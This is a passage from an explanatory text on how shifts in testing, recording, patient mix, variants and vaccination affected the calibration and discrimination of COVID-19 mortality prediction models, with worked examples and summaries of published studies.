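When testing expands from 10% to 50% of mild cases, the death rate among confirmed cases falls by more than half and the model predicts about two and a half times too many deaths, even though the same people are infected and the same people die. An analyst who looked only at the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) could easily conclude that treatment had improved.

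The AUROC changes because the rule has a single cut-off, and in that case

AUROC = (share of deaths that were severe + share of survivors who were mild) / 2

The rule's AUROC, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, is (0.957 + 0.527) / 2 = 0.74 at 10% testing and (0.816 + 0.848) / 2 = 0.83 at 50%. It rises because nearly all the extra mild patients are survivors, whom the rule ranks correctly. With everyone tested, the AUROC falls to 0.80 because the records now include all 9 deaths among mild cases, which the rule ranks as low risk. The PPV is 20% at every testing level because the rule flags the same 100 severe patients each time, and 20 of them die.

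### When recorded severity repairs calibration

If the records include severity, a model can learn that the risk of death is 20% for severe cases and 1% for mild ones. At 50% testing, it predicts 100 × 0.20 + 450 × 0.01 = 24.5 deaths, which matches the number that occur. The change in testing policy is then pure covariate shift.

This works only under one condition. With x again standing for a patient's recorded features, Bayes' rule gives

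P(death | x, tested) = P(death | x) × P(tested | x, will die) / P(tested | x)

The last two terms cancel when, among people with the same recorded features, those who will die are as likely to be tested as those who will survive. P(death | x, tested) then stays the same however many tests there are. If doctors choose whom to test based on an unrecorded factor that affects survival, the terms do not cancel, and a change in testing policy causes concept shift.

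Suppose that 100 of the 900 mild cases are frail people, of whom 5 die, and that 4 of the other 800 die. The records show severity but not frailty. While tests are scarce, doctors give all 90 tests available for mild cases to frail people, and 4.5 of them die, so the model learns a risk of 5% for mild cases. Later, testing reaches all 100 frail people and 350 of the others, and 6.75 of these 450 die. The model predicts 22.5 deaths among them and 42.5 in total, including severe cases, but only 26.75 occur, so O:E is 0.63. A model without severity would have had an O:E of 0.38, so recording severity corrects part of the error.

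Hospital models that use measures of severity, such as oxygen levels, breathing rate and blood tests, are better protected against changes in testing policy than models built on case reports with little more than age and sex. But severity data don't help when they are missing or when their meaning changes. For example, being in hospital is a reasonable sign of severe COVID-19 when doctors test only people with breathing trouble, but a much weaker one when they test everyone they admit.

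### Why the US case fatality rate fell in 2020

The case fatality rate (CFR), the share of confirmed cases who die, fell in the United States from 7.9% at the first peak in mid-April 2020 to between 1% and 2.3% at the second peak in mid-July. *Unpacking the Drop in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) examined six explanations for the fall. Better treatment, mutation of the virus, and smaller doses of virus due to masks and distancing would each improve an infected person's chance of surviving. The other three can lower the CFR even if nobody's chances improve: more tests, younger patients, and the delay between a positive test and a death, which makes the rate look low while cases are rising.

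Between the first and second US waves, the number of tests rose by 435% nationally and by 696% in Florida, and the median age of Florida's cases fell from 52 to 40. The second wave was real, since the share of tests that came back positive also peaked again in July, but the increase in testing made it look larger next to the first. Nationally, the July peak was higher than April's in cases but lower in hospitalizations and deaths.

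To remove these effects, Cheng and colleagues used the hospitalization fatality rate (HFR) within each age group. They grouped patients by the date of their positive test or case report and waited at least 30 days for outcomes:

HFR on day t = (cases from day t who enter hospital and die) / (cases from day t who enter hospital)

They reasoned that very sick people go to hospital whether or not tests are plentiful, and that hospitals tested their patients fairly thoroughly throughout. In the 1,000-person example, if the severe cases are the ones in hospital, the HFR is 20% in every row of the table, while the CFR falls from 20% to 2.9%. Grouping by age accounts for the younger patients, and following the same people from test to outcome accounts for the delay between the two.

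The table gives their estimates for the two peaks.

| Age group | National, 15 April | National, 15 July | Relative change | Florida, 15 April | Florida, 15 July | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 17% | 10% | −37% | 9.2% | 10% | +11% |
| 60–69 | 27% | 19% | −29% | 19% | 21% | +12% |
| 70–79 | 40% | 29% | −28% | 32% | 33% | +3.5% |
| 80 and over | 57% | 43% | −24% | 47% | 48% | +2% |
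| All ages | 30% | 18% | −39% | 24% | 23% | −2.6% |

Nationally, hospital patients of every age did better in July, but by much less than the fall in CFR suggests. In Florida nothing clearly changed, as the intervals around all the changes include zero. Florida's estimated HFR rose slightly in each age group but fell overall because the July patients were younger, an example of Simpson's paradox.

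One possible reason for the contrast is that better treatment in Florida had to make up for hospitals under far more strain than in April. Another is that the national cases came from different places in April and July. New York alone had 48% of the national cases recorded in the first half of April, when its hospitals were overwhelmed, but far fewer cases in July.

In the final version of the study, which runs to December 2020, the HFR fell by at least 17% in Florida and at least 55% nationally, compared with a drop of 70.8% to 91.1% in the overall CFR. In an earlier version that stopped at 1 November, the Florida HFR drop was at least 42%, so the estimate depends heavily on the end date or on later changes to the data. Neither version supports President Trump's July 2020 statement that mortality among adults was 85% lower than in April.

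Hospitalization status was unknown or missing for 41% of Florida's cases and 48% of national cases, and death status was unknown or missing for half of national cases. Cheng and colleagues counted every unknown or missing value as "no". If a fifth of hospital patients die but the death field is blank for half of those deaths, the recorded HFR is 10%. If a state then starts filling in the field more carefully, its death rate will appear to rise.

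Reporting practices added further errors. New Jersey, Illinois and Connecticut had filed nearly all their cases on one or two dates, so the researchers dropped them. The national file included 4.7% of the Texas cases known from other counts, and 11 Texas hospitalizations for the whole period. It included 69% of Florida's cases. The date of the positive test was missing for 63.5% of national cases, so the analysis used the date each case reached CDC, which produced spikes on days when a state sent in a batch. The Florida file had a test date for every case and is more reliable, but it has problems too. *Changing COVID-19 cases and deaths detection in Florida* (Toh, Cummings and colleagues, 2024) reports that a state audit found numerous irregularities in Florida's case and death reports.

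These gaps directly affect mortality models. Inclusion in the CDC cohort that Zhou and colleagues used depends on the hospitalization field, which was blank for many people in 2020.

### A laboratory score in Bern

Testing can also become more selective. In *Revalidating the prognostic COVID-19 severity assessment (COSA) score for variants of concern*, Schöning, Liakoni and colleagues (2022) rechecked a score that their hospital in Bern, Switzerland, was using to sort patients by risk. The score adds points for male sex and six blood measurements, such as C-reactive protein, sodium and hemoglobin. A total of 6 or more indicates a high risk of severe COVID-19, defined as intensive care admission or death.

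The researchers built the score on patients who tested positive between February and mid-November 2020, then retested it on patients from the following twelve months. The AUROC fell from 0.85 (95% interval 0.82–0.88) to 0.80 (0.76–0.84). They considered the score still valid because the intervals overlap. Part of the fall may be because the first figure was measured on the same patients used to develop the score, which usually overstates a model's performance.

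The later patients were much sicker. Severe cases made up 40.9% of them, against 27.2% of the original cohort, and the share who died rose from 8% to 24%. The researchers reported higher likelihoods of a severe outcome, 69.1% and 37.4%, because they divided severe cases by non-severe ones (208/301 and 171/457) instead of by all patients.

Schöning and colleagues suggest two causes: the restriction of laboratory testing to hospitalized patients, and new variants. Their counts allow a rough check of the first. About 77% of the original patients were inpatients, compared with practically all of the later ones. Among the original inpatients, 163 of 482 (34%) had a severe outcome, so leaving out the outpatients accounts for about half of the rise from 27% to 41%. Sicker inpatients must explain the rest, and the variants may have contributed, although the team had no sequencing data for either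 cohort. The drop in AUROC is also expected, because removing mild patients, who are easy to rank, reverses the change in the 1,000-person example.

### Patients who came to hospital for something else

Hospital records do not label the incidental cases found by screening on admission. In *Distinguishing Admissions Specifically for COVID-19 From Incidental SARS-CoV-2 Admissions*, Klann, Strasser and colleagues (2022) had clinicians review the charts of 1,123 patients with a positive test who were admitted to four US health systems between March 2020 and August 2021. The clinicians judged that 68% had been admitted because of COVID-19 and 26% for another reason, such as injury, surgery or full-term labor, and were unsure about 6%. The incidental share ranged from 13% to 36% across health systems and from 0% to 75% over time.

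The share of incidental cases was higher in the summer months, when there was less virus around. A widespread virus produces more incidental cases, but it also produces more patients who are ill with COVID-19, so the share doesn't necessarily rise. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 people a week for other reasons, 1% of whom carry the virus, and 75 more people for COVID-19. Incidental cases are then 10 out of 85, or 12%. If infections double, both groups double and the share is still 12%. The share rises when hospitals resume postponed operations, as they did after the first waves, or when infection becomes less severe. If the hospital admitted only 25 people for COVID-19 instead of 75, the share would be 29%. Some people also test positive for weeks after they recover, which raises the share once a wave has passed.

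A larger Canadian study, *The burden of incidental SARS-CoV-2 infections in hospitalized patients across pandemic waves* (McAlister, Hau and colleagues, 2023), followed the share of incidental infections into the omicron period. It sorted 14,290 infected patients, admitted through 47 emergency departments between March 2020 and July 2022, by their main diagnosis at discharge.

| Role of COVID-19 in the admission | Share in wave 1 | Share in the omicron wave | Died within 30 days, whole period |
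|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 88% | 53% | 16.5% |
| Possible contributor, such as a fall or a stroke | 2% | 7% | 5.6% |
| Incidental | 10% | 41% | 9.1% |

If each group's death rate had stayed the same, this change in mix alone would have lowered mortality among infected inpatients from about 15.5% to about 13%. A model that was calibrated in the first wave and did not use the reason for admission as a predictor would then have an O:E a little above 0.8 in the omicron wave, before accounting for any effect of vaccines or the variant itself.

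Oxygen levels and similar inputs should correct part of this error, because only 14.5% of the incidental patients needed extra oxygen in the emergency department, compared with 43% of the direct group. But these inputs may correct too much, because incidental patients had slightly more active cancer and more alcohol or drug misuse than the direct group, and one in eleven died within a month. A model trained on patients with COVID-19 pneumonia has little basis for estimating the risk of a patient with a bowel obstruction and normal lungs.

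Incidental cases are hard to remove because there is no standard way to identify them. McAlister and colleagues found that CDC's definition attributed roughly 10% fewer admissions to COVID-19 than their own did. Since January 2022, Massachusetts has counted an infected patient as hospitalized for COVID-19 if doctors ordered the steroid dexamethasone. In the Canadian data, 53% of the direct group and 18% of the incidental group received that drug, so this rule would have misclassified many patients in both groups, although the figures include months before the drug was standard treatment. Definitions that rely on discharge diagnoses are more accurate, but those diagnoses aren't available when a model makes its prediction on the first day. The boundary is unclear even to clinicians, because 75% of the incidental patients had at least one symptom that could have come from COVID-19.

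Klann and colleagues also looked for signs available early in the stay, such as doctors ordering both C-reactive protein and ferritin, two blood tests for inflammation, whatever the results. At one health system, this sign identified 76% of the true COVID-19 admissions and correctly excluded 85% of the incidental ones. At another, it identified only 42% of the true admissions, probably because few of the orders were recorded in the data.

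### Which measurements get recorded

Testing rules determine who is in the data, but what the data contain about each person depends on the habits of doctors and laboratories, which also changed. Klann and colleagues found that in the first half of 2020, the only strong sign of a COVID-19 admission at all four health systems was a diagnosis code for "other viral pneumonia". In the second half, blood tests such as C-reactive protein, ferritin and troponin became informative as standard order lists spread. By 2021, the antiviral remdesivir and a new code for pneumonia due to COVID-19 had become predictive at one of the systems. A model fitted to the codes of spring 2020 could not have given the new code any weight, because it did not yet exist.

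*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of change clinical presence shift. Clinical presence is the pattern of contact between patients and the health system, meaning which measurements staff take and when. In a clinical presence shift, this pattern changes, but patients' true condition and its relation to survival given the pattern stay the same. Because a model uses recorded values rather than true ones, the change causes both covariate shift and concept shift.

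A hypothetical ward has 100 patients, of whom 30 are severely ill with a 30% risk of death and 70 are moderately ill with a 5% risk. At first, doctors order ferritin tests only for the severely ill, so a model learns to assign a 30% risk to patients with a ferritin result and a 5% risk to those without one. It correctly predicts 12.5 deaths. The hospital then adds ferritin to the standard orders for every infected patient. If the model relies on the presence of the result, it now predicts 30 deaths while 12.5 still occur, so the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) is 0.42.

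Leaving out the timing and absence of tests does not necessarily make a model safer. Jeanselme and colleagues used records of 31,692 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, before COVID-19. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted on weekends, when doctors order fewer tests for patients who are doing well. Models that ignored the timing and absence of tests ranked patients less accurately. A network that learned to predict the next measurements as well as survival lost the least performance on weekend patients, on average 0.011 in a measure like the AUROC, compared with 0.016 for a similar network that ignored the timing and absence of tests. The uncertainty around each figure is about 0.01, so the advantage is suggestive at best.

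Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested a larger change, again with intensive-care data unrelated to COVID-19. The models were trained on 7,762 patients from a single hospital. Including the frequency and timing of measurements raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 for later patients at that hospital, but brought no clear gain at 204 other hospitals (0.819 without this information and 0.818 with it). Including trends in the measured values, such as a falling blood pressure, improved predictions in both settings. When Pike deleted three quarters of the measurements to imitate sparser monitoring, the models that used timing and frequency did worse than those that did not. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored their advantage, but the retrained models performed worse on complete records.

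## How patient mix, treatment, vaccination and variants change risk

A hospital's death rate would have changed during the pandemic even if the hospital had tested the same people and recorded the same measurements throughout. The patients it admitted differed from month to month, and the chance of survival for similar patients also changed. A model can adjust for differences in patients without being updated, but not for changes in survival among similar patients.

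### Separating who is admitted from how likely they are to die

Mortality in month t is the average risk of all types of patient, weighted by how common each type is:

Mₜ = Σₓ Pₜ(x) Pₜ(death | x)

Here x is a type of patient, such as an age group. Covariate shift changes the first factor, the patient mix, and concept shift changes the second, the risk of death for each type of patient.

The table extends the hypothetical hospital example used earlier to explain the two kinds of shift. A model based on age predicts a 2% risk for young patients and a 20% risk for old ones. In the third month, a new treatment cuts the risk in both groups by a quarter.

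| Month | Young / old patients | True risk, young / old | Mortality | Predicted mortality | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 2% / 20% | 11% | 11% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80% / 20% | 2% / 20% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80% / 20% | 1.5% / 15% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 0.75 |

The large fall in the death rate between months 1 and 2 doesn't make the model less accurate, because the model predicts it from the patients' ages. After the small fall between months 2 and 3, the model predicts a third too many deaths. A hospital that monitored only its death rate would check the model in month 2 instead of month 3.

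How much of the total fall, 6.8 percentage points, comes from the mix depends on the order of the steps. In the table, the mix accounts for 5.4 points and the treatment for 1.4. If the treatment had come first, it would have lowered mortality from 11% to 8.25%, a fall of 2.75 points, and the change in mix would have accounted for the other 4.05. A common solution is to average the two orders. With R(x) for the risk of type x, Δ for the change between two months and a bar for their average,

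ΔM = Σₓ ΔP(x) R̄(x) + Σₓ P̄(x) ΔR(x)

Patient mix then accounts for 4.7 points and risk for 2.1. Any estimate of the share of a fall in mortality due to patient mix depends partly on a convention like this one.

Some treatments help only certain patients. Steroids, for example, lower deaths among those who need oxygen or a ventilator. If a treatment cut risk by a quarter in old patients only, O:E would be 0.82 with the 80/20 mix and 0.77 with the 50/50 mix. A correction factor estimated in one month can therefore be wrong in the next if the patient mix changes, even if treatment stays the same.

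The split also depends on which variables x includes. If x left out age, the fall from 11% to 5.6% would look like a fall in risk. Florida's hospital death rate similarly fell in 2020 only because the patients were younger. The patient mix can also change abruptly, as it did in June 2021, when the ages and home states of patients in the national CDC data shifted.

### Why a correct model ranks similar patients less well

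Patient mix affects the AUROC even when every predicted risk is right. If patients are alike, their risks are close together and which of them die is largely due to chance, so the AUROC is lower.

Suppose the true risk of death is 1% for patients under 50, 5% at 50–69, 15% at 70–79 and 25% at 80 and over, and a model predicts exactly these risks. Its AUROC is 0.75 in a cohort with equal numbers in each group, but 0.58 in a cohort split equally between the two oldest groups. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) is 1 in both cohorts, and no model using only these age groups could have a higher AUROC in either.

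To interpret a fall in AUROC, an analyst therefore needs to know what a correct model would have scored on the new patients. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values for this purpose. One is the case-mix-corrected AUROC, also called the model-based AUROC. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to compute it. The analyst applies the model to the new patients, draws a simulated death or survival for each of them from the predicted risk, and measures the AUROC against the simulated outcomes, repeating the draw at least 100 times. In a large cohort, the result is close to

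Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) wᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

where the sums run over all pairs of different patients. The term pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the chance that patient i dies and patient j survives if the predictions are right. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i has the higher predicted risk, one half if the two are tied and 0 otherwise. The formula uses no real outcomes, so only the mix of predicted risks can change the result.

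If the model above is tested on the older cohort, but the true risks there are now 20% at ages 70–79 and 22% from age 80, the measured AUROC is 0.52. The case-mix-corrected AUROC is 0.58, so about 0.17 of the total fall from 0.75 comes from the narrower age range and 0.06 from wrong coefficients. The O:E ratio is 1.05, close enough to 1 that the problem would be easy to miss.

Nieboer and colleagues showed in simulations that a change in patient mix can also hide a decline in a model's performance. When they made the patients less varied and left the predictor's effect unchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the case-mix-corrected AUROC also fell. When they made the patients more varied and the effect a third weaker, the AUROC stayed at 0.92, but it would have been 0.96 if the model had still been correct. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the decline. The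 model still ranked patients as well as its single predictor allowed, but its predicted risks were too extreme.

Patient mix has a substantial effect in real data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 on their original data to 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the AUROC on new patients to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. For another heart disease model, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that the C-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

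COVID-19 models are especially sensitive to patient mix because so much of their accuracy comes from age. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reports an AUROC of 0.77 for the 4C score among adult inpatients in Ontario, and 0.73 for age alone. *Prediction modelling in older adults* reports an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.74 for the score in hospital cohorts of people aged 70 and over. The cohorts also differed in country and period, so the narrower age range probably explains only part of the difference.

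*Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) compares the AUROC of models that predict the need for a ventilator or intensive care with a case-mix-corrected benchmark, which is the AUROC expected for the same patients if the model's coefficients were correct. The Northwell model reached an AUROC of only 0.69 for ventilation among New York patients in late 2020, but the benchmark was 0.67, so its coefficients did not explain the low score. When the same model predicted intensive care admission in the Netherlands, its AUROC was 0.80 against a benchmark of 0.69, because the predictors had stronger effects there than the model's coefficients implied.

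### Falling risk in 2020

Mortality among hospital patients fell sharply during the first wave, and changes in patient mix explain only a small part of the fall. *Changes in in-hospital mortality in the first wave of COVID-19* (Docherty, Mulholland and colleagues, 2021), from the British research network behind the 4C score, covers 63,972 adults admitted to 247 hospitals between 9 March and 2 August 2020. Of those admitted in the first seven weeks, 32.3% died within 28 days, compared with 16.4% of those admitted in the last seven.

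The later patients were less ill on arrival but had more chronic diseases. The share without symptoms rose from 5% to 28%, and the share needing oxygen or a ventilator fell. Before adjustment, the odds of death fell by 35% per seven-week period. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and hospital, they fell by 42%, and after further adjustment for chronic diseases and severity of illness, the fall was still 39%. Docherty and colleagues attributed 10.2% of the fall in mortality to patient mix and severity and 22.2% to changes in breathing support and steroid use. Most of the fall remained unexplained. Docherty and colleagues suggest that patients may have caught smaller doses of virus and that hospitals were under less strain.

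The improvement was also uneven. Among ward patients who received only oxygen, mortality fell from 35% to 21%, while among patients on invasive ventilators it was 41% at the start and 42% at the end. A model whose predictions were scaled down to match the average would have predicted too few deaths among patients who went on to need a ventilator.

Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut, went through two surges between March 2020 and February 2021. Of the 6,477 COVID-19 patients it discharged in that time, 14.2% died in hospital or left for a hospice. A regression on their electronic health records, with a flexible curve for the date of admission, shows the risk falling almost in a straight line over the year, with no rise in the second surge. The regression adjusts for age, sex, chronic diseases, breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure, so the risk fell even for patients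 with similar records. A model fitted to the first surge would have predicted too many deaths in the second.

Risk did not clearly fall for the tenth of patients who came from long-term care facilities. The old model might have remained well calibrated for them. In that case, lowering every patient's predicted risk by the same factor would have introduced a new error for some of the frailest people. Better care is a plausible explanation for the fall in risk among the other patients, but the data cannot confirm it because the records used for the regression did not include treatments.

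*COVID-19 treatment combinations and associations with mortality* reports that mortality in another health system, which did have treatment data, fell from 19.9% in March and April 2020 to 10.1% in May to July. A model with patients' characteristics and treatments produced adjusted rates of 7.4% and 4.9%. When the researchers added a variable for the period itself, the second rate dropped to 2.0%. More than half of the adjusted fall appeared only with this variable, so it came from something that the data on patients and treatments did not capture.

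Patients' viral load may be one such factor. *Changes in SARS-CoV-2 viral load and mortality during the initial wave* reports that, among 4,887 New York inpatients, those who arrived with a high viral load had 2.34 times the odds of death of those with a low one. Viral load declined steadily over the wave, but mortality rose from 14.9% in the first week to 28.4% in the third before falling to 8.7% in the last, so viral load cannot have been the only cause of these changes in mortality.

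*Variation in US Hospital Mortality Rates for Patients Admitted With COVID-19* found that risk-adjusted outcomes improved in all but one of the US hospitals studied over the first six months of the pandemic. They improved less where local infections were rising, which is consistent with crowding making outcomes worse.

### Variants and age in nine countries

In the EuCARE project, a European research collaboration, Hedberg, Parczewski and colleagues (2024) compared deaths in hospital across the variant waves, including the wild-type wave (the original strain and its early descendants). They studied 38,585 adults admitted to ten centres in nine countries (seven in Europe, plus Kenya and Mexico) between February 2020 and October 2022. Patients counted if they tested positive in the 14 days before admission or at any time during their stay, so the cohort includes incidental cases. The outcome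 was death in hospital within 28 days.

| Variant | Patients | Median age | Unvaccinated | Died, all ages | Died, 70 and over | Died, unvaccinated and 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-type | 19,763 | 65 | 100% | 14% | 27% | 27% |
| Alpha | 6,387 | 62 | 93% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| Delta | 3,640 | 60 | 65% | 9% | 19% | 19% |
| Omicron | 8,795 | 72 | 23% | 6% | 10% | 17% |

Patients aged 70 and over made up 42% of the wild-type group and 54% of the omicron group. If the risk at each age had stayed the same, mortality would have risen from 14% to about 16%, but it fell to 6%. A model that used only age and was fitted to the wild-type patients would have had an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of just under 0.4 in the omicron period. Comparing the raw death rates understates this error because the omicron patients were older.

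Nearly all the measurable improvement in survival was among older people. Among patients aged 18 to 49, only 1% to 2% died in any period, too few to show a difference between variants.

Hedberg and colleagues compared variants using a subdistribution hazard ratio, which compares rates of death while treating discharge as a competing outcome. They adjusted for age, sex, chronic diseases and calendar time. For patients aged 70 and over, the ratio for delta against omicron was 1.66 (95% interval 1.29–2.13). Among the unvaccinated it was 1.21 (0.81–1.82), which is compatible with no difference. They conclude that the fall in mortality seems to reflect immunity from vaccines and earlier infections, and that milder variants may also have contributed.

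Because 58% of the patients came from Stockholm, the results describe that city's hospitals better than those in the other eight countries. Omicron also includes several subvariants. Mortality was 9% for the first, BA.1, and 5% for BA.2, which replaced it. After adjustment for age, sex, chronic diseases and vaccination, the hazard ratio for BA.1 compared with BA.2 was 1.92. A model that used the variant name as an input would therefore still have missed a large change within omicron.

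### Vaccination and earlier infection are often missing from the records

Vaccination can change a patient's risk without changing anything else in the record. Let v be vaccination status and x the recorded features. If v is missing from the data, the risk that a model tries to learn is

Pₜ(death | x) = Σᵥ Pₜ(v | x) P(death | x, v)

Suppose that patients with the same x have a 20% risk of death if unvaccinated and 8% if vaccinated, and that both risks stay constant. Their average risk is 16.4% when 30% of them are vaccinated and 11.6% when 70% are. A model can adjust for this change if the data include vaccination status v. Otherwise, the average risk for a given x changes, which is concept shift.

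Incomplete vaccination records help only partly. In the table, a model is fitted when 30% of patients are vaccinated and used when 70% are. In the middle row, 40% of vaccinated patients have no vaccination on record, so the model treats them as unvaccinated.

| What the data contain | Predicted deaths per 100 patients | Actual deaths | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vaccination | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1.00 |
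| 60% of vaccinations | 13.9 | 11.6 | 0.83 |
| No vaccinations | 16.4 | 11.6 | 0.71 |

The middle row becomes inaccurate because more of the patients without a vaccination record are actually vaccinated. As overall vaccination rises from 30% to 70%, the vaccinated share of this group rises from 15% to 48%, and the group's true risk falls from 18.2% to 14.2%.

US data can realistically miss 40% of vaccinations, because employers, pharmacies and mass vaccination sites gave many doses without billing insurers. By August 2021, 60% of US residents aged 12 and over were vaccinated, but only 36% of people in the insurance data used for *Durability of the Single-Dose Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine in the Prevention of COVID-19 Infections* had a vaccination on record. Linking the data to Louisiana's vaccine registry confirmed that about 40% of vaccinations were missing. *Use of Immunization Information Systems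 in Ascertainment of COVID-19 Vaccinations* found that even after insurance data were linked to registries in 11 states, they missed between 15.1% and 47.1% of people with at least one dose, compared with CDC's estimates. Hospital records have the same weakness. *Community risks for SARS-CoV-2 infection among fully vaccinated US adults by rurality* notes that the "unvaccinated" patients in its large pool of US health records are patients without a documented vaccination.

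Coley, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Derived Prediction Model*, used 67,530 infections among adult patients of Kaiser Permanente Washington between April 2020 and autumn 2022. They excluded people whose infection was first recorded on the day of admission or in hospital, and people who received antiviral treatment outside hospital. Their model predicts hospitalization or death within 14 days, and vaccination history is one of its 19 predictors. Hospitalization or death followed 43.6 of every 1,000 infections among people with no recorded vaccine dose, 12.6 among those with two doses and 7.9 among those with three or more.

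The rate also fell from 42.7 per 1,000 in 2020 to 8.7 in 2022. Almost everyone infected in 2020 was unvaccinated, so subtracting the 2020 infections from the unvaccinated total gives a rough estimate of 10,600 infections among unvaccinated people in 2021 and 2022. Their rate was about 44 per 1,000, as high as in 2020, compared with about 11 among people with at least one dose. This suggests that vaccination was important, but the unvaccinated infections probably came disproportionately from 2021, before omicron, and the vaccinated ones from 2022, so the comparison mixes the vaccine's effect with the variant's.

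Earlier infection also lowers risk, but it is harder to record than vaccination because many mild infections never led to a recorded test. Many EuCARE centres could not collect data on earlier infections, and Hedberg and colleagues point out that even complete test results and antibody data would miss some of them. As more people recover from unrecorded infections, a model fitted to earlier patients predicts too many deaths, just as it does when vaccination data are missing.

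### Variant, vaccine or treatment

It would be useful to know how much of a fall in mortality each cause explains, but they changed together. Among EuCARE patients aged 70 and over, mortality was 10% with omicron and 19% with delta, a ratio of 0.53. If a milder virus multiplies the risk by a and greater immunity multiplies it by b, the data give

a × b = 0.53

This equation fits a virus about half as deadly with no help from immunity, but it also fits an equally deadly virus infecting people with twice the protection. Unvaccinated patients would provide a second equation if they had no other new protection. Their mortality fell from 19% to 17%, a ratio of 0.89, which would make a about 0.89 and b about 0.59. But many of them had probably already had COVID-19 by the omicron period, so immunity may explain part of the fall. More incidental cases and new antiviral drugs would also lower the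 ratio.

Vaccinated and unvaccinated inpatients are hard to compare because vaccination also affects who reaches hospital. If it keeps healthy people out of hospital more often than frail people, the vaccinated patients who are admitted will be frailer. This may be why delta patients aged 70 and over had the same 19% mortality whether or not the vaccinated were included. It also fits the finding that 18% of omicron patients had weakened immune systems, compared with 8% of delta patients. The records measure such frailty only roughly.

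Only 14% of EuCARE patients had a sequenced virus. For the rest, Hedberg and colleagues assigned the variant from the country and date of admission, so within a hospital the date almost determined the variant. Adjusting for calendar time can therefore separate the variant's effect from everything else that changed only if the variant's effect was sudden and the other changes were gradual. That assumption is doubtful because booster campaigns and omicron arrived within weeks of each other.

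Adjustment that includes calendar time can reverse a comparison between variants. In the raw data for patients aged 70 and over, 27% of those with wild-type virus died, against 22% of those with alpha. After adjustment, the wild-type patients had a lower hazard of death than the alpha patients (hazard ratio 0.81, 0.71–0.91). The model attributed much of the improvement in survival since early 2020 to calendar time, so alpha patients looked worse than the trend.

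Comparing places could in principle help separate the effects of variants and vaccines, since they arrived at different times. But for patients aged 50 to 69, the adjusted ratio for wild-type against delta was 0.20 in Sweden and 1.14 in the other countries. A gap this large suggests that local admission rules or care affected the estimates. Randomized trials, such as the British steroid trial, are the most reliable way to isolate a treatment's effect, but they measure it only in the patients and conditions of the trial.

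A hospital that only wants accurate predictions for next month can correct its model without knowing why mortality changed. The reason matters when someone wants to use the corrected model elsewhere or predict how long the correction will last. If mortality fell because of immunity, a model recalibrated on well-vaccinated patients would predict too few deaths in a population with little protection. Hedberg and colleagues cite Hong Kong, where omicron was deadly among older people with low vaccination rates. Adding the date to a model does not identify the cause, because the date reflects every cause at once. A trend fitted to one wave therefore cannot show which causes will continue into the next. Van Klaveren and colleagues found that the Northwell model, which included the date of admission, still predicted too many deaths after New York's mortality halved between the first two waves.

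## Evaluating a model month by month

Hospitals use mortality models on patients who arrive after the training data end. To estimate how well a model would have done on such patients, Zhou and colleagues borrowed backtesting from finance, where analysts test a trading rule on past prices, using only the prices known on each date. Their procedure, Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time (EMDOT), simulates deploying a model in nearly every month of a dataset and evaluates each model through the end of the data.

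### The procedure

1. The analyst numbers the months from 1 to T and randomly divides each month's patients into a training, a validation and a test part. In the CDC data these parts hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the patients, and in the Pennsylvania data 50%, 25% and 25%.
2. The analyst picks a month t as the simulated deployment date, the last month whose data the model may use. The months that supply data for building the model are in-period, and all months after t are out-of-period.
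3. The analyst fits the model to the training parts of the in-period months and uses their validation parts to choose settings, such as the depth of the trees.
4. The in-period test uses only the test part of month t.
5. The out-of-period tests use all patients of each later month. The model's staleness is the number of months between t and the test month.
6. The analyst moves t forward by one month and repeats the steps until t reaches T.

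Suppose the simulated deployment date is August 2020, the sixth month of the CDC data. The model's in-period result comes from testing it on a tenth of that month's patients. Its 21 out-of-period results come from testing it on patients from each month between September 2020 and May 2022. The model is two months stale when tested on patients from October 2020.

People who backtest forecasts often test each model only on the next period and then average the results. Zhou and colleagues test each model on every later month because hospitals may use the same risk score for years. They also report each month's results separately, since an average can hide a sudden change.

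The in-period result is somewhat optimistic because the training data include other patients from the same month, which in effect makes it a time-agnostic split within month t. The first result that resembles real use is at a staleness of one month. For the Pennsylvania data, even that is too early, because a hospital must wait 90 days for outcomes. August is the first full month in which a hospital could use a model trained on patients up to the end of April, and by then the model is four months stale.

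### Recent data, all data and a control

Zhou and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the training months. Sliding-window training uses the four months up to and including t, while all-historical training uses everything up to and including t:

sliding window: training parts of months t − 3, t − 2, t − 1 and t

all-historical: training parts of months 1, 2, …, t

Recent patients should resemble the next ones more closely, but a longer history contains more deaths to learn from. A direct comparison of the two rules cannot separate these effects, because the training sets differ in both age and size. The researchers therefore added a control, subsampled all-historical training, which draws a random sample from the whole history that is as large as the sliding window's training set. The difference in AUROC then splits into two parts:

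sliding window − all-historical = (sliding window − subsampled) + (subsampled − all-historical)

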